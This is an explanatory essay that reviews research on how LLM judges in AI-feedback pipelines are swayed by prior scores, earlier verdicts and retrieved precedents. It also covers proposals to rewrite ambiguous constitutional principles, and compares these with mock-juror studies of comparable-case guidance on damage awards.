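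In a closer look at GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision and 4.36 when it included a prior score. It hardly mattered whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the effect may not be anchoring in the usual sense, where an estimate moves toward whatever number a person has just seen. One explanation is that the model took any failing score as a sign that someone had already rejected the text. On a summarisation text, however, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the prior score was higher, so one text is not enough to settle the mechanism. The researchers never tried a prior score above the threshold, so their data can't show whether undeserved praise would have raised the scores.

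A second experiment used categories, which are closer to the labels in AI feedback. A person had labelled each of 441 messages from a company's compliance system as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got about half of them right, and GPT-4.1 judged them again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong (21.62%) when it saw no earlier label, but only 25 (11.26%) when it saw the classifier's wrong label. The researchers report this as blocking 48% of corrections. Merely calling the message a revision did not lower the correction rate (22.97%). For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without seeing a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%) after seeing it. Some labels might have changed on a second run anyway, but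 GPT-4.1's agreement with the supplied wrong labels also rose across all 219 messages, from 11.42% to 18.72%.

The obvious changes to the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias. On one summarisation text, the total effect on GPT-4.1 was −0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, −0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and −0.63 when the model had to reason through each criterion before scoring (chain-of-thought). The effect was larger with reasoning because reasoning raised the score the model gave when it saw no prior score. When it did see one, it gave almost the same score whether it reasoned or not (3.83 and 3.82).

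The warning worked better on the compliance messages. On messages the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.43% whether or not it was shown a wrong label. With the ordinary prompt, a wrong label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points. A developer who relies on such a warning would therefore have to test it on their own model and task.

### Earlier verdicts on other cases

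Temkit's experiment is closer to the use of precedents, because the earlier verdicts concerned other items. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each test item either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, and all were correct. The main experiment used 84,088 model calls.

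Temkit reports that models shifted toward the prevailing verdict in a conversation's history, by about five percentage points on average and more strongly after negative histories. The numbers don't support this. Temkit's bias score is the change in how often a model gives a target answer, which is "no" after balanced or mostly negative histories and "yes" after mostly positive ones. A negative score means the model gave the target answer *less* often than in a new conversation.

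| Earlier verdicts | Target answer | Reported score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | no | −0.113 | about +11 points |
| Evenly split | no | −0.101 | about +10 points |
| 90% "yes" | yes | +0.053 | about +5 points |

By this definition, the models became more lenient after every kind of history, and most lenient after a run of rejections. The five-point average combines scores with different targets. If "yes" is the target throughout, the average shift is nearly nine points.

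Two other results in the paper fit this reading. On code review, Temkit found that GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 in a new conversation and a higher probability after every history, including the negative ones. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern. Temkit also lists five forum comments, including an angry demand for a refund, that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten when it judged them alone and approved ten times out of ten after mostly negative verdicts.

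The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones, but not that models copy the majority. A mostly positive history made the models less likely to answer "yes" than a balanced one did. People sometimes react this way too, when an average candidate looks worse after a series of excellent ones. A smaller experiment in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also found more leniency when Qwen2.5-3B checked all of an answer's criteria in one call. It judged that the answer met more of them than when it checked each one separately. The effect on a larger model was smaller.

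Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgements with trivia questions to test whether a long conversation alone could explain the shift. GPT-4.1 Nano's "no" answers on code review fell by 30 points after balanced judgements, but by only 5 after trivia, which was not statistically significant. Llama's fell by 45 points after balanced judgements and 18 after trivia. Most of the change therefore came from seeing earlier items judged, although for Llama the conversation itself also contributed.

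Fifty earlier verdicts had about the same effect as five in the main experiment. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so the results can't show whether the three precedents in Yao and colleagues' design would be enough to produce the effect.

Borderline cases may be the most vulnerable, and they are where a developer would most want precedents. Temkit found an average score of −0.135 on items where a model had been most uncertain and −0.041 where it had always given the same answer. These averages again mix the two targets. Temkit also found a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty and the size of the change in either direction, but noise accounts for some of it. If a model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", its share of "yes" answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average between two sets of ten tries, even if nothing has affected it.

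The two studies differ on which tasks are most at risk. Code review was the least affected of the four tasks in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study and the most affected of the three in Temkit's.

### Recorded decisions as labelled examples

A prompt with precedents has the same form as a few-shot prompt, which gives a model several solved examples and then an unsolved one. Each past case is followed by its decision, and the new case's decision is left for the model to fill in. A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, so the earlier decisions make certain words more likely in the new one.

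A model can fill the gap without interpreting what "knowledge" means in the principle. It can favour the most common decision in the prompt (majority-label bias) or the last one (recency bias). Temkit traces both biases to 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues. The model can also copy the decision from the example that most resembles the new case. With the three camera cases, majority-label bias would favour "violates", since two of the three have that decision. If the child case came last, recency bias would favour "complies".

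Early research seemed to show that the labels in such examples hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy on a range of classification tasks barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the model what the inputs looked like and which answers were possible. If the same were true of precedents, a few wrong decisions in the case store would do little damage.

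*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) complicated this. Wei and colleagues reversed the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly answered as they would have anyway, but large models tended to follow the reversed labels. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt makes precedents useful, but it also lets a model learn from wrong ones.

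In *Z-ICL*, Lyu and colleagues described a copying effect, in which a model tends to repeat the label of an example whose text is very close to the new input. Retrieval systems are designed to find such examples. This may be why retrieved cases shifted decisions toward the recorded ones in Yao and colleagues' refund experiment, while Temkit's earlier items, which were not chosen for their similarity to the test item, did not.

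The idea that examples make a judge more consistent also goes back to at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. They gave GPT-4 a few example judgements before asking it to compare two answers. With the examples, GPT-4 kept its verdict after the answers swapped places in 77.5% of comparisons, up from 65%. The researchers warned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy and that the examples could introduce new biases. They also measured resistance to a change in the order of the answers, not label drift.

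Later work supports the warning about new biases. Temkit cites a study by Gupta and colleagues in which majority-label and recency biases persisted in models of different sizes, and one by Agarwal and colleagues in which very long lists of examples overcame some of these biases. Li, Dou and colleagues began the research for *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) after an incident with a judge that scored a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a four-point answer, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They don't say by how much or in which direction, but a developer who adds one precedent to fix one type of case should re-check the others.

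### When an earlier verdict helps

These results don't show that a judge should ignore earlier verdicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a reference point can help calibrate human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. Their experiments could not have found such a benefit for models, because the prior scores on the 20 texts were random and the labels shown with the compliance messages were always wrong. In normal use, the older classifier would have supplied the right label about half the time, but the researchers did not test how much GPT-4.1 gained from seeing the right label.

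Li and colleagues did test informative reference points. They had five models score responses from two benchmarks with human scores, and added a reference answer with its own score. When that score was between 1 and 4, three of the models tended to give the new response a similar score, as critics of earlier verdicts would expect. But reference answers with full marks brought the scores closer to the human ones, across the five judges, than lower-scoring references or no reference did. They also changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark, about twice as many as reordering the scoring guide did.

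A large change in a judge's scores is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. The full-mark answers also had an advantage unrelated to their score, because they came with the benchmarks, while the researchers generated the weaker ones with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A full-mark answer to the same question also shows the judge what a good response contains, which a score alone does not.

In the invented panel of three judges, precedents made a single judge more accurate when the precedents' decisions fitted the new case more often than the judge was right alone, and less accurate when they fitted less often. This threshold applies to judges who copy blindly. A judge who can tell good precedents from bad ones could benefit from a less reliable case store, and GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed able to do so in Chen and Zhang's first experiment. The threshold is low for borderline cases because a judge working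 alone is close to guessing. But people may disagree about those cases too, so the recorded decisions are also less likely to be right.

### From the same answer to another case

A prior score is a rating of the same answer the judge is assessing. If it comes from a competent judge, it is direct evidence of the right score, and a model that assumes so is behaving reasonably. But a bare "Prior score: 2.1" gives the judge nothing to examine. A precedent is about a different case, so its decision is evidence only to the extent that the two cases share the facts the principle depends on, and the judge can reject it by pointing to a difference. For example, if the flatmate knew nothing about the camera but the father has been told, the judge has a reason to set the flatmate case aside.

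The size of Kapetanovic and colleagues' effects therefore doesn't transfer to precedents. Their finding that a visible label can sway a judge even when it is wrong and their mixed results with warnings probably do. A warning is harder to write for precedents because they are meant to influence the label, whereas the developer can tell the judge to disregard a prior score completely.

Temkit's earlier verdicts changed the models' answers even though they concerned other cases and were correct, as a developer would want the decisions in a case store to be. But the models saw these verdicts as their own earlier replies in a conversation, and nothing suggested that they should guide the next reply. A judge that receives retrieved precedents is usually meant to use them, much like jurors who are shown awards from comparable cases.

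Temkit's balanced histories favoured neither verdict, yet they raised "yes" answers by about ten points. A developer who compares labels with and without precedents might see a similar shift just because the judge was shown other judged cases, regardless of how it used their decisions.

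## The view that the principle text should be clarified instead

If judges disagree because a principle is unclear, a developer can rewrite the principle instead of showing the judges past cases. In the invented camera example, the developer could replace "without that person's knowledge" with "unless someone has told that person about it". The label for the father with dementia is then "complies", as it is for anyone else in his position. The developer could also leave the text alone and tell the judge how to read it, for instance to give every word its ordinary meaning. Either way, the label still depends on the published wording, and someone who objects can argue with the rule itself without searching a case store for the decisions behind the label.

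He and colleagues argue for this by comparing AI feedback with the American legal system. When a statute is vague, agencies write more precise regulations, legislatures amend the text, and judges follow conventions for interpreting it. Constitutional AI has no equivalent. The judge model applies some reading of "harm" or "privacy", and nobody checks which one. The researchers tested two remedies, instructing the judge and revising the rule.

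### Measuring disagreement over a rule

He and colleagues ask a set of "reasonable interpreters" whether a response complies with a rule, and then calculate the Shannon entropy of the answers:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters who give the answer y. With two possible answers, D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the interpreters split evenly. If nine of twelve say "complies" about the father's camera, D is 0.81. A single dissenter among five interpreters raises D from 0 to 0.72. Like kappa, D does not show which answer is right.

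The researchers averaged D over 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. They used the 56 rules they had adapted from Anthropic's constitution.

### Telling the judge how to read the rule

He and colleagues tested the first remedy with five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as interpreters. They picked the five rules on which these models disagreed most and added one of twelve reading instructions to the prompt. They adapted the instructions from *Reading Law*, a manual by the judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. The "narrow" instruction is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and the "broad" instruction is to serve the purpose even when that conflicts with the literal text.

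| Rule (shortened) | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad; harmonization) |
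| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule, so a developer would have to test them rule by rule. The broad reading worked very well for assumptions about the user but slightly increased disagreement about human control. Even the best instructions left a lot of disagreement, since 0.4 is what a panel of five would average if one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations.

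It is also unclear whether the legal content of the instructions reduced the disagreement. "Harmonization" means reconciling the parts of a principle that conflict, yet this instruction gave the lowest disagreement on a one-sentence rule about caution, which has no conflicting parts. The researchers chose the five rules because the plain prompt produced so much disagreement on them, so almost any other prompt might have produced less. They didn't include a control prompt with irrelevant advice of the same length, which would have helped to settle this.

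### Rewriting the rule

For the second remedy, He and colleagues made twelve interpreters from one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, by giving it each of the twelve instructions in turn. They again took the five rules with the most disagreement, which were different this time. A smaller model then revised each rule in a loop.

1. The smaller model receives the rule and three conversations on which the twelve readings clashed.
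2. It writes ten revisions.
3. The judge applies every revision to a separate set of conversations under all twelve readings.
4. The revision with the lowest average D becomes the new rule. The loop stops when a round improves D by less than 0.01, or after ten rounds.

The prompt includes an instruction to keep the original meaning, but this selection step does not reward doing so. After revision, the rule "minimize long-term risks for humanity" required "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The researchers say that such revisions were too closely tailored to particular examples. Seven people compared the five revised rules with the originals, and only one rule was judged by a majority to have kept its meaning.

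The researchers also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included a penalty for large edits:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average D) + 0.2 × (similarity to the original text)

Similarity here means how few characters the revision changes. This worked much better. The table shows the revisions from a model trained on all five rules together. The last column is the average of the seven people's scores, from 1 (the meaning is mostly preserved) to −1 (the meaning is significantly changed).

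| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | D before | D after | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Do not infringe upon anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Include nothing that violates freedom of thought | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
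| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

These are large reductions on conversations that the model had not seen in training, and a majority of the seven people accepted all five revisions. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. If a user asks for a soup recipe, for example, the answer doesn't oppose torture. A strict reader of the original rule might say that the answer violates it, while a reader who looks to the rule's purpose would say that it complies. Under the revised rule, both would say that it complies, because a recipe doesn't promote torture either. Much of the agreement may come from making the rule easy to satisfy in unrelated conversations.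 A rule that nearly every response satisfies also gives a judge little reason to prefer one response to another.

Average disagreement can be low even when disagreement is high on the cases that matter most for label drift. He and colleagues formally define the problem as reducing disagreement on the *worst* case, but in the experiments they reduced the average. An average of 0.033 is compatible with an even split on about 3% of conversations, and those could be the borderline ones. The experiment also compared twelve readings by one model at one time, so it didn't test whether different models, or successive versions of one model, agree more about the revised rules.

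People can do the rewriting instead. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe how they wrote the policies for a content moderation model of that name. They drafted a policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. An automated labeller based on GPT-4 then applied both wordings to the same posts. People read only the posts on which the labels differed, decided which label was more faithful to the draft, and revised the wording. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of violations that a labeller finds with the share of its "violation" labels that are right.)

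This loop uses cases to find gaps in the principle text, and a person decides how to fill them. But it can miss an ambiguity that the labeller always resolves the same way. If the GPT-4 labeller took "knowledge" to mean "was told" under both wordings, the labels would match and nobody would notice that the father's case was unclear.

### Disagreement that has good reasons

The developer could also change "knowledge" to "awareness at the time", and the father's case would then be labeled "violates". Either revision reduces D to zero if all the interpreters follow it, so D cannot help the developer choose between them. The choice depends on how much privacy a person with dementia should have when a relative is worried about him, and thoughtful people disagree about that.

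Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating this kind of disagreement as an error. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model picking one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle on one. They discuss He and colleagues' finding that the five judge models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations about whether a response showed a desire only for humanity's benefit. They take this as a sign that the rule leaves a moral choice to whoever applies it. If all the judges had agreed, the problem would remain and might be worse, because the agreement would make one reading look like the only correct one.

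Some of that 85% probably has a more mundane cause than differing moral positions. The conversations were a random sample of what people ask a chatbot, and most presumably had little to do with the benefit of humanity. The models may have disagreed about whether an answer on spreadsheets can show a desire to benefit humanity at all.

The objection is stronger for the rules that do involve a moral choice, but even if those rules stay vague, the judge model has to choose a reading every time it produces a label, and nobody will see which. He and colleagues found that all five of their models tended to read rules broadly by default, though to different degrees and not on every rule. If the text is revised, people can at least see the choice and dispute it. The objection is therefore mainly a reason not to let an optimiser choose the wording. The researchers on both sides are closer than they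 first appear, since He and colleagues accept that ambiguity is sometimes valuable, warn that their method doesn't guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended, and want people to review the result.

The same objection applies to precedents. Recording "complies" for the father's case also settles the question, and whoever recorded it may have had no more authority than the optimiser. But a precedent settles fewer questions, because it leaves open what "knowledge" means for a sleeping guest or a small child. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some judges deliberately decide cases narrowly for this reason. They tentatively suggest that a model could compare a new case with a few precedent-like examples instead of applying an abstract definition.

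They also describe a proposal by Willner, one of CoPE's developers, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people responsible for the policy. That would bring the father's case to someone entitled to decide it, if the model's verdicts vary with the wording mainly when a case is unclear.

### Changing the rule and keeping the case

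Clarifying a principle helps only if the judge's labels follow its text. Several research groups have tested whether they do by changing the principle while keeping the case the same.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians, and had a small language model rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B judged the same answers under both versions. Its verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another.

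The right figure may not be 100%, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If the criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises the patient not to", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The judge, a small model, was also insensitive to changes in the answers. When the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a satisfying answer with a violating one, the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

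More recent judges respond much more to the text. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four inexpensive commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge records of AI agents' actions against a safety policy. When the policy changed from strict to lenient (for example, from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations"), 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. Almost all of them changed from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

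Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing what it required, and three people checked each rewrite. They first had every record judged three times under the original wording to measure how often verdicts change when the wording doesn't. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this baseline. For three of the four models, the most harmful edit was moving an exception from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the front. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no changes beyond the baseline.

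These results support clarification in one respect, because the judges followed the policy when it became more lenient. But a flip rate doesn't show whether the right verdicts changed. The results also weaken Willner's proposal, because between 18% and 43% of all the changes Weng and colleagues observed were on clear cases after a harmless rewording. Many of the cases the paraphrases flag may therefore not need a person's attention.

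A developer can train a judge to depend on the text. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote up to about 25 versions of a policy for a subject such as hate speech, from very permissive to very strict. They trained CoPE on the same posts under contradictory versions, so a post could be a violation in one training example and acceptable in another. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would do badly on this data.

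On posts and policy versions held back from training, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, and 73% for harassment, compared with 30%. Both scored 88% for self-harm. This is a strong result for a model with only 9 billion parameters, although the lead researchers work for the company that built it. It is indirect evidence that CoPE follows the policy text, because the scores are for whole subjects and don't show how often a label changed correctly when only the policy changed. The held-back policies were also variations on policies in the training data. The method requires policies clear enough for people to apply them almost identically, and "Minimize overall threats to humanity" would not be clear enough.

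Such tests depend on which cases are used. If "consent" replaces "knowledge" in the camera rule, the flatmate case is still a violation, so a judge that gives it the same label is correct. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers a way to find more useful cases. Its method includes prompting a language model with two versions of a policy to write short scenarios that comply with the first and violate the second.

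### The reply from precedent

Supporters of precedent can answer that a clearer text only moves the uncertainty to other cases. The rule "unless someone has told that person about it" makes the father's case easy, but it doesn't settle whether a woman has told her father if she used a language he barely speaks, or whether a landlord has told a tenant about a camera by mentioning it on page nine of the lease. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain that a definition can remove ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, but often leaves vagueness, where the meaning is settled but its boundary is not. A recorded decision about the lease would at least show the next judge how one borderline case was decided.

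Each attempt to cover more cases can also introduce mistakes. One of He and colleagues' longer revisions turned "respect everyone's privacy" into a rule that begins by requiring that "no individual or group is directly or indirectly identified". Read literally, this forbids a model from naming the president of France. Four of the seven people who checked it still thought it mostly preserved the original meaning. Adding exceptions is also risky, because some of Weng and colleagues' judges were strongly affected by where an exception appeared.

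Some evidence from safety training favours using cases. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares models that reason from detailed safety rules with models that learn from cases showing correct and incorrect behaviour. Training with cases made models less harmful and less likely to refuse harmless requests. But these models answered users rather than labelling other models' answers, and they learned from the cases during training. The result therefore doesn't show what a judge would do with precedents retrieved into its prompt.

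No one seems to have published an experiment that labels the same items once under a revised text and once with retrieved precedents. He and colleagues list respect for earlier rulings as one way courts stay consistent, but didn't test it. Chen and Zhang compared cases with guidelines that nobody had tried to improve. The two papers' results can't be compared directly either, because He and colleagues measured agreement between readings, while Chen and Zhang mainly measured accuracy.

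## What happens when people decide after seeing comparable cases

Seeing past decisions might make judges more consistent but also move them all away from the right answer. American lawyers have long argued about this trade-off in damages for pain and suffering. Juries get almost no guidance on how much to award, and they award very different sums for similar injuries. In 2001 the federal judge Richard Posner recommended telling them what people had received in similar cases, as English courts routinely do. Critics of such proposals object that no two cases are the same, so old awards could distort new ones. They add that if the old awards were arbitrary, following them would make new awards consistent but still arbitrary.

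In *The Logic of Comparable-Case Guidance in the Determination of Awards*, Bavli (2018) argued that information about comparable cases would make awards more accurate as well as more predictable. He and the statistician Reagan Mozer then tested the argument in a large randomised trial.

### The trial with mock jurors

In *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, Bavli and Mozer (2019) paid people on Mechanical Turk 20 to 30 cents each to act as jurors. The first experiment had 5,458 participants and the second had 2,521. Each participant read a short case and decided how much money to award. In the airbag case, participants set punitive damages against a carmaker that had hidden a defect that left a driver with a severe brain injury. In the cancer case, they set damages for the pain and suffering of a young mother who was dying because a company had dumped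 waste in a river.

The first experiment had 22 conditions. Two control groups, one for each case, saw only the facts and ordinary jury instructions. The other 20 groups also saw what juries had awarded in "previous similar cases", given as an average, a range or a list of five awards, and were told they could use or ignore this information.

The past awards were invented. Bavli and Mozer chose the amounts from a pilot study in which 400 people had decided the same two cases without guidance. The unbiased sets centred on the pilot study's median award. The biased sets centred on its 30th percentile, to imitate a court that had picked badly matched cases. These were the lists for the airbag case:

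| | Narrow list | Wide list |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | $500,000, $500,000, $1m, $1m, $1m | $10,000, $52,500, $1m, $5m, $10m |
| Biased | $50,000, $50,000, $100,000, $100,000, $100,000 | $1,000, $5,250, $100,000, $500,000, $1m |

In the cancer case, the bias only halved the middle award, from $2 million to $1 million. In the second experiment, the bias ran the other way, and past awards were about three times too high.

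Bavli and Mozer measured spread as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the airbag case, seeing past awards reduced spread overall, and the biased sets did so as well as the unbiased ones. But the wide unbiased sets increased it, and it also rose in several tests in the cancer case. The wide list in the cancer case ran from $200,000 to $15 million, while three quarters of the control group had awarded $5 million or less. The second experiment used narrower lists, and spread fell in every condition. People apparently took their idea of a normal range from the awards they saw, so a case store full of inconsistent decisions might make labels less consistent.

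The unbiased sets did not change the median award, which stayed at $1 million in the airbag case. They did raise the average of the awards' logarithms in the first experiment, possibly because the largest sum on a list led people to award more. The biased sets moved awards in the direction of the bias in both experiments.

Narrow biased sets of past awards influenced participants more than wide ones. In the airbag case, the two biased lists had the same middle value, and the narrow list lay entirely within the range of the wide one, but the narrow list lowered awards more. Giving more weight to a narrow list is sensible if past juries agreed because the answer was clear, but participants couldn't tell whether the awards were similar for that reason or because someone had selected them badly.

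Participants also knew only the amounts awarded in the earlier cases. A participant who suspected that one of those cases involved a milder injury couldn't check this and discount that award. In this respect, the past awards were more like the bare prior scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues showed to language models than like precedents with facts. Bavli and Mozer suggest that courts could add summaries of the facts, but they didn't test this.

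### How total error can fall while bias rises

To weigh the smaller spread against the distortion, Bavli and Mozer used the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an award and the correct award. It has two parts:

total error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average award and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance of the awards from their own average. The first two rows below use Bavli and Mozer's example of a claim worth $100,000, and the third row adds an extreme case. Errors are in millions of squared dollars.

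| Awards by four juries | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $50,000, $150,000, $200,000 | $100,000 | 0 | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| $90,000, $93,000, $97,000, $100,000 | $95,000 | 25 | 14.5 | 39.5 |
| $25,000 from all four | $25,000 | 5,625 | 0 | 5,625 |

The juries in the second row are slightly biased, but most claimants would prefer them to those in the first, whose awards are correct only on average. Few would choose the juries in the third row, who always award a quarter of the right sum. But these juries also have a lower total error than those in the first row, because consistency lowers squared error even when all the awards are wrong.

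This way of measuring error suits a claimant, who goes to trial once. A developer trains a model on many labels, so random errors partly cancel out across similar cases, but a shared bias remains. If the developer averages *n* independent labels, the total error becomes bias² + variance/*n*. With two labels per case, the scattered juries in the first row (3,125) do better than the uniform ones in the third (5,625). They would need about 250 labels per case to do better than the juries in the second row. The more labels a developer can pool, the less bias is worth accepting for the sake of consistency.

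### What the accuracy result rests on

Nobody knows the correct award for a brain injury. Bavli and Mozer define it as the average award if the same case were tried many times without information about past awards, and they estimated it with the control group's median. They point out that their argument assumes only that less variability is good and that any shift in the typical award is bad, so it works even if no correct award exists.

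The second assumption is strict, because past awards get no credit for correcting a mistake that unguided jurors share. But the definition also makes accuracy a measure of closeness to what people would have decided without seeing past cases. If most annotators misread "knowledge" in the camera principle, a precedent that made the misreading unanimous would count as improving accuracy. Bavli and Mozer accept that reducing variability could be undesirable if the unguided awards were badly biased, though they see no reason to expect this in their data.

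By Bavli and Mozer's measure, past awards reduced total error in every condition of the first experiment, including the biased ones. The reductions in the second experiment were significant in all but two tests. They conclude that past awards improve accuracy even when the earlier cases are not comparable.

A few huge awards strongly influenced this result. In the airbag case, the control group's total error was 146 trillion squared dollars. Thirteen of the group's 249 members awarded more than $50 million. The researchers counted each of those awards as exactly $50 million to limit its influence, but the thirteen awards still account for about 125 of the 146 trillion. Seeing past awards cut the share of such extreme awards from 5.2% to 0.9%, which would have greatly reduced the total error whatever happened to the other awards.

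The measure could therefore hardly detect the bias. If every participant had copied a past award of $100,000 when the correct award was $1 million, each award would have been $900,000 too low, but the total error would have been 0.81 trillion, which would count as a 99% improvement.

Bavli and Mozer checked whether outliers explained the results by repeating four important tests with awards capped at $5 million in the airbag case and $10 million in the cancer case. The narrow sets, biased and unbiased, still improved accuracy. But even with the caps, the unguided awards were so scattered that accuracy would have improved if everyone had simply copied the same figure. In the airbag case, a quarter of the control group awarded $3 million or more and a quarter awarded $100,000 or less. These two groups alone bring the total error to at least 1.2 trillion.

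The trial is good evidence that seeing past awards makes people more consistent, and that a biased set of awards shifts their decisions toward the bias. The gain in consistency outweighed the distortion, but that result depends on how inconsistent these people were at the start. A judge model that already gives a case the same label nine times out of ten has much less variance to remove, so the gain might not outweigh the distortion.

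### From sums of money to labels

Awards lie on a scale, while most labels in AI feedback are categories. An award can be slightly too low, but "violates" is either the right label or the wrong one. This changes the arithmetic of the trade-off. Count "complies" as 1 and "violates" as 0, and suppose that "complies" is the correct label for the father with dementia:

| | Judges who say "complies" | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
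|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precedents | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Precedents favour "complies" | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Precedents favour "violates" | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The total error is the share of judges who are wrong. Precedents reduce the variance equally in the last two rows, but they cut the error to a quarter in one and more than double it in the other. With two labels, the variance on a case depends only on how the judges split. Unlike jurors, who can move closer together around the same median award, judges who are evenly divided between two labels can't agree more without favouring one of them.

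*Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, by Hans, Reed and colleagues, reports three experiments in which a total of 1,064 mock jurors set damages for mild or severe concussions. Some received guidance from the injured person's lawyer in words, numbers or both. Even without guidance, participants recognised which injuries were severe and gave higher awards for them. Numerical guidance made awards for severe injuries less variable in all three experiments, but it didn't improve the match between awards and severity, which was already strong.

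Hans and colleagues argue that people first judge an injury as, say, low or high and then struggle to find a sum that fits. Guidance helps mostly with the second step. If that also explains much of the benefit in Bavli and Mozer's trial, annotators who only choose between "violates" and "complies" should gain less, since they never have to convert their judgement into a number. Annotators who rate responses from 1 to 5 are somewhere in between, because they have to decide how bad a 2 is, but the scale limits how far off they can be.

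Several findings should still apply to labels. Past decisions can make people more consistent, as Chen and Zhang also found when crowd workers' labels came from the precedents they had marked. A one-sided set of past decisions probably shifts labels toward its side, and a mixed set gives less guidance. The reduction in extreme awards doesn't apply when there are only two labels, and the conclusion that even badly chosen cases improve accuracy shouldn't be extended to labeling.

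The trial also can't show whether people who had seen past awards still distinguished between cases that deserved different treatment. Each participant saw only one case, and nobody compared a mild and a severe version of it alongside the same past awards. Hans and colleagues warn that award schedules can push different cases toward similar sums, and that it is hard to say which cases are alike. In AI feedback, the equivalent would be an annotator who gives the father's case the same label as the flatmate's because both involve a camera in a kitchen.

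### Similarity when the rule is clear

The mock jurors had little guidance except the past awards, because the instructions told them there was no exact standard. An annotator also has a principle to apply, and if it is clear enough, past cases might not matter. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a rule that settles every case and checking whether earlier examples still influence them.

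Allen (1990), in *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, gave people such a rule for sorting pictures of imaginary animals into two categories and let them practise. He then showed them new animals, some of which looked most like an old animal from the same category and others most like an old animal from the opposite one. People were slower and less accurate with the second kind. They usually noticed their mistakes at once, so they hadn't forgotten the rule. When asked why they had made these mistakes, fewer than half mentioned similarity to old animals. Allen and his supervisor, Lee Brooks, published the best-known account of this effect in 1991.

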